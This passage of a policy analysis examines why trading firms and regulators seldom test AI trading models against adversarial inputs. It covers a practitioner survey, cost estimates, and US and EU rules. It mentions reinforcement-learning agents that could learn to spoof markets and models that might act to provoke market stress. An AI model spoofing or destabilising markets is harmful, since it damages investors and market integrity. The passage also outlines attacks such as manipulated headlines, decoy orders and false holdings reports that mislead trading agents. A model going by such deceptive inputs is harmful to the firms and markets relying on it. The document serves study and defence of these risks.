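A firm that publishes a weakness in its model shows attackers what to exploit, reveals something about its inputs and may alarm its investors. Much of the benefit goes to rivals, who can fix the same weakness without having to find it themselves. An academic who made the same discovery would gain a publication. These incentives could explain why firms that do test their models keep quiet about it, but this is conjecture based on what firms would sensibly want, without evidence of what any firm has decided.

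Data suppliers have a different reason not to address the problem. Refinitiv doesn't promise in its terms of service that its data will be free of errors, or that it will correct them, so the customer may have to bear any loss.

Outsiders can still look for weaknesses in tools that many traders share, without a firm's cooperation or access to its model. Rizvani and colleagues examined three trading platforms, Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, and concluded that all three were vulnerable to their altered headlines because the platforms do little to clean text collected from the web. The researchers warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

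### Order limits and human supervisors

Firms may tolerate a deceived model as long as other controls limit the harm it can do. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the wholesale-markets standards body FMSB, draws on discussions with members, who most often use AI to supply forecasts and other inputs to larger trading systems. The limits on orders operate outside the AI. FMSB recommends concentrating on models' outputs and these independent controls as models become harder to interpret. FESE (2025), which represents European exchanges, also wants people to make the final decision where AI creates financial risks, including in trading strategies.

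Firms' reliance on limits and supervisors is documented. This reliance is a plausible but unproven reason for skipping adversarial tests, since a firm could easily use those controls and run the tests too.

Limits work best against large mistakes. In the first section's example, the deceived system pays €10.02 each for 300 shares that it could immediately resell for only €10.00, a loss of €6. If this happened 100 times a day for 250 days, the loss would total €150,000, although every order was small and normally priced. A throttle on repeated trades might stop it, depending on the threshold the firm had set.

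Model checks have similar gaps. FMSB's minimum standard for validation is that a model gives the same output under the same conditions. A model can meet that standard even if the same decoy causes the same error every time. FMSB also points out that a firm can compare a forecast with what later happened, even if nobody can explain how the model reached it. This comparison should reveal a large drop in accuracy, but not whether an attacker caused it.

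FMSB lists susceptibility to cyber threats and fraud in a table of model risks, but none of its three case studies involves an outside attacker. In one, the model itself could learn to spoof, because market-making agents trained by reinforcement learning might discover that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them affects the chance that their other orders fill.

The review also finds that people supervise all current AI in wholesale trading. Retail customers, however, can leave agents to look for trades overnight without supervision.

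### What practitioners think

In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues surveyed people who work in financial technology to find out whether their simulated trading system, and the attack on it, resembled anything in the industry. They sent a 13-question form to 83 people and received 27 valid replies. Twelve respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds, and 14 were quantitative researchers. The table shows how many people chose each answer to the four most relevant questions. The second and third questions allowed more than one answer.

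| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How common is AI in your industry for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading? | Very common 7, common 6, somewhat common 6, rare 4, never used 2, not sure 2 |
| What do you use AI for? | Research summaries 13, internal tools or chat 12, news sentiment 9, headline classification 9, trading signals 9 |
| Who prepares news data for analysis or trading models? | Data suppliers 16, in-house team 10, shared responsibility 8, trading platform or broker 3, not sure 2 |
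| How realistic is it that manipulated news misleads an AI system and causes a wrong trading decision? | Very realistic 9, somewhat realistic 15, not realistic 2, not sure 1 |

Twenty-four of the 27 respondents found the attack at least somewhat realistic. But the question would also cover ordinary hoaxes, which have misled human traders many times. A respondent could answer "very realistic" while thinking of the false tweet about the White House and have no opinion on hidden text or lookalike letters.

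The answers are only limited evidence of how widely news-driven AI is used. Nineteen people considered it at least somewhat common in their industry, but only nine reported using it, or planning to, for news sentiment. The first figure may be inflated because it relies on people's guesses about other firms, and people in finance often hear that other firms are using AI.

The sample is also small. Even if the 27 practitioners had been chosen at random, the true share using or planning to use AI for news sentiment could be anywhere from about 19% to 52%. But Rizvani and colleagues approached people they had found on LinkedIn and elsewhere, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. They decline to generalise from the results.

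None of the four questions put to the 27 respondents was about whether their firms had ever tested a model against an attacker. Their answers to that question would have been more useful here than anything in the table.

The group's 2025 paper on altered prices included a user study that was similarly meant to support the claim that the simulated trading system was realistic. It had only seven participants, too few to establish that. Even if a third of all practitioners considered the system unrealistic, seven chosen at random would all consider it realistic about 6% of the time.

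### Perhaps the threat is small

Firms may have considered these attacks and reasonably decided to spend their money elsewhere. Rizvani and colleagues note that real attackers often prefer simple, cheap methods to the gradient calculations used in most academic papers. Some of the frauds described earlier, such as taking over a trader's account, are simpler than any adversarial perturbation, and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack of the academic kind on a live trading model.

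In the earlier example, spending €20,000 to test and repair the model and prevent the whole €150,000 loss would be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack during the year were above 13%. Spending €200,000 wouldn't be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. The repair may also reduce the model's ordinary profits, as the retraining by Nehemya and colleagues suggests.

A lack of evidence that criminals profit from attacks is a plausible reason for firms to have done little testing, but it doesn't explain academics' inattention well. Academics have spent more than a decade altering photographs to fool image classifiers without waiting for such evidence. They had free images, a standard test and a leaderboard, and the lack of these for trading probably matters more to them than the size of the threat.

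The existence of easier frauds is a reason to test a model against those frauds first, rather than to leave it untested. A firm could test how its price-prediction model responds when somebody posts and cancels one large, crude order, or when its news supplier repeats a hoax. Neither test requires computing a gradient, and spoofers and hoaxers have been active in markets for decades.

### What the rules require firms to test

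A legal duty to test would override most of these reasons, since a firm would have to pay for the test whether or not it expected to benefit. In 2020, Nehemya and colleagues urged regulators and traders to address the risk. The table summarises the main US and EU rules as they apply to trading models.

| Rule | Testing or review | Inputs chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (15c3-5) | Yearly review of order controls | No specific test |
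| RTS 6 (EU) | Tests before use, yearly stress tests, yearly simulated cyber-attacks | Partly covered, if the attacker has to break in |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Tests on new data, comparison with outcomes, monitoring | No specific test, and not enforceable |
| EU AI Act | Strict duties for high-risk systems only | Covered by name, but trading is not high-risk |

The market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) applies to brokers and dealers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have inappropriate prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. Each firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes periodic tests of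 the controls as the basis for this certification. These tests cover the filter that orders pass through but not the forecasts that lead to them. A hedge fund that trades through a broker relies on the broker's filter.

RTS 6 goes further by requiring a firm to have testing methods in place before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended manner and works effectively in stressed markets. A supervisor could argue that being misled by a decoy is unintended behaviour, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for it. Algorithms that only suggest trades for a person to carry out by hand are exempt from the testing requirements.

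The yearly stress test checks whether a firm's systems can keep up with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. But a successful attack may involve very little traffic, since the decoys that worked on Goldblum and colleagues' models for Ford stock averaged 0.4% or less of the shares in the order book.

Firms must also simulate cyber-attacks every year, and their emergency plans have to cover the loss or alteration of critical data. These duties could help against an intruder on the price feed. But testers may well stop once they have shown they can get in, without checking what altered prices would do to the forecast. Decoy orders and false news don't require a break-in.

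RTS 6 also requires firms to compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time where those records are available in real time. This comparison should expose one of the attacks on LLM agents, a false report of current holdings, which cost the procedural agent in *TradeTrap* 61% of its money.

The UK has its own version of these requirements in the FCA Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems*. In the EU, supervisors had been applying the rules differently, and ESMA (2026) named testing as one of the areas of disagreement in its non-binding February briefing. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, explains that RTS 6 doesn't explicitly mention AI but that ESMA expects firms to consider it in their yearly self-assessment. Firms should also take into account the full range of signals that a neural network or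 another advanced model might produce when they set their order limits. This would restrict what a deceived model could do but wouldn't make it any harder to deceive.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance for US banks. The Fed issued it with two other banking agencies, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes testing models on data they haven't seen, checking data quality, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and "effective challenge", or criticism by independent experts with the standing to force changes. Such an expert could attack the model, but the guidance doesn't recommend it. It also states that the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

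This guidance covers a bank's price-prediction network but not an LLM trading agent, because the agencies left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It also isn't written for hedge funds and independent trading firms, some of which rely heavily on machine learning.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that deals with adversarial examples by name. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err and against poisoned training data. Models that score consumers' creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, but trading models are not, as Macfarlanes notes. What counts as high-risk is open to review every year. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* argues that the duties for providers of high-risk systems may be superior to the EU's existing rules for firms that use trading algorithms. The duties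 are clearly superior to those rules on adversarial inputs.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adversarially test them for systemic risks. A trading agent may run on one of these models, but the developer doesn't have to test whether a false headline would make the agent sell.

### Regulators worry more about what models do

Official statements since 2025 show more concern about AI harming markets than about people deceiving AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A year later the Bank was exploring "kill switches" for trading systems. RTS 6 already requires each firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, but this helps only after someone notices that something is wrong with the system.

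IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, listed malicious uses among its main concerns in a March 2025 consultation report on AI in capital markets. The others were faulty models and data, dependence on a few suppliers, and the way people interact with AI. The report set no testing requirements.

In the US, NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines official terms for adversarial tests, but financial regulators have moved more slowly. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* reports that the CFTC set up an Innovation Task Force in March 2026 to cover AI and autonomous systems, along with cryptocurrencies and prediction markets. It also warns that dozens of funds could build on the same few language models and make the same trades.

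Market regulators have a good reason for these priorities. Their rules mostly protect the public and the market from trading firms, and the law on spoofing punishes the person who deceives. A firm that loses €6 to a decoy has its own incentive to deal with the problem. This reasoning is weaker when one false report could make hundreds of agents sell the same share, as in Wang and Saxena's simulations, because investors who don't use an agent would also lose money.

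According to KPMG (2026), US banking agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI models, including the generative and agentic models that the April guidance left out. The agencies could ask whether banks test their trading models against deliberate deception. Banks could answer that question without disclosing the models.
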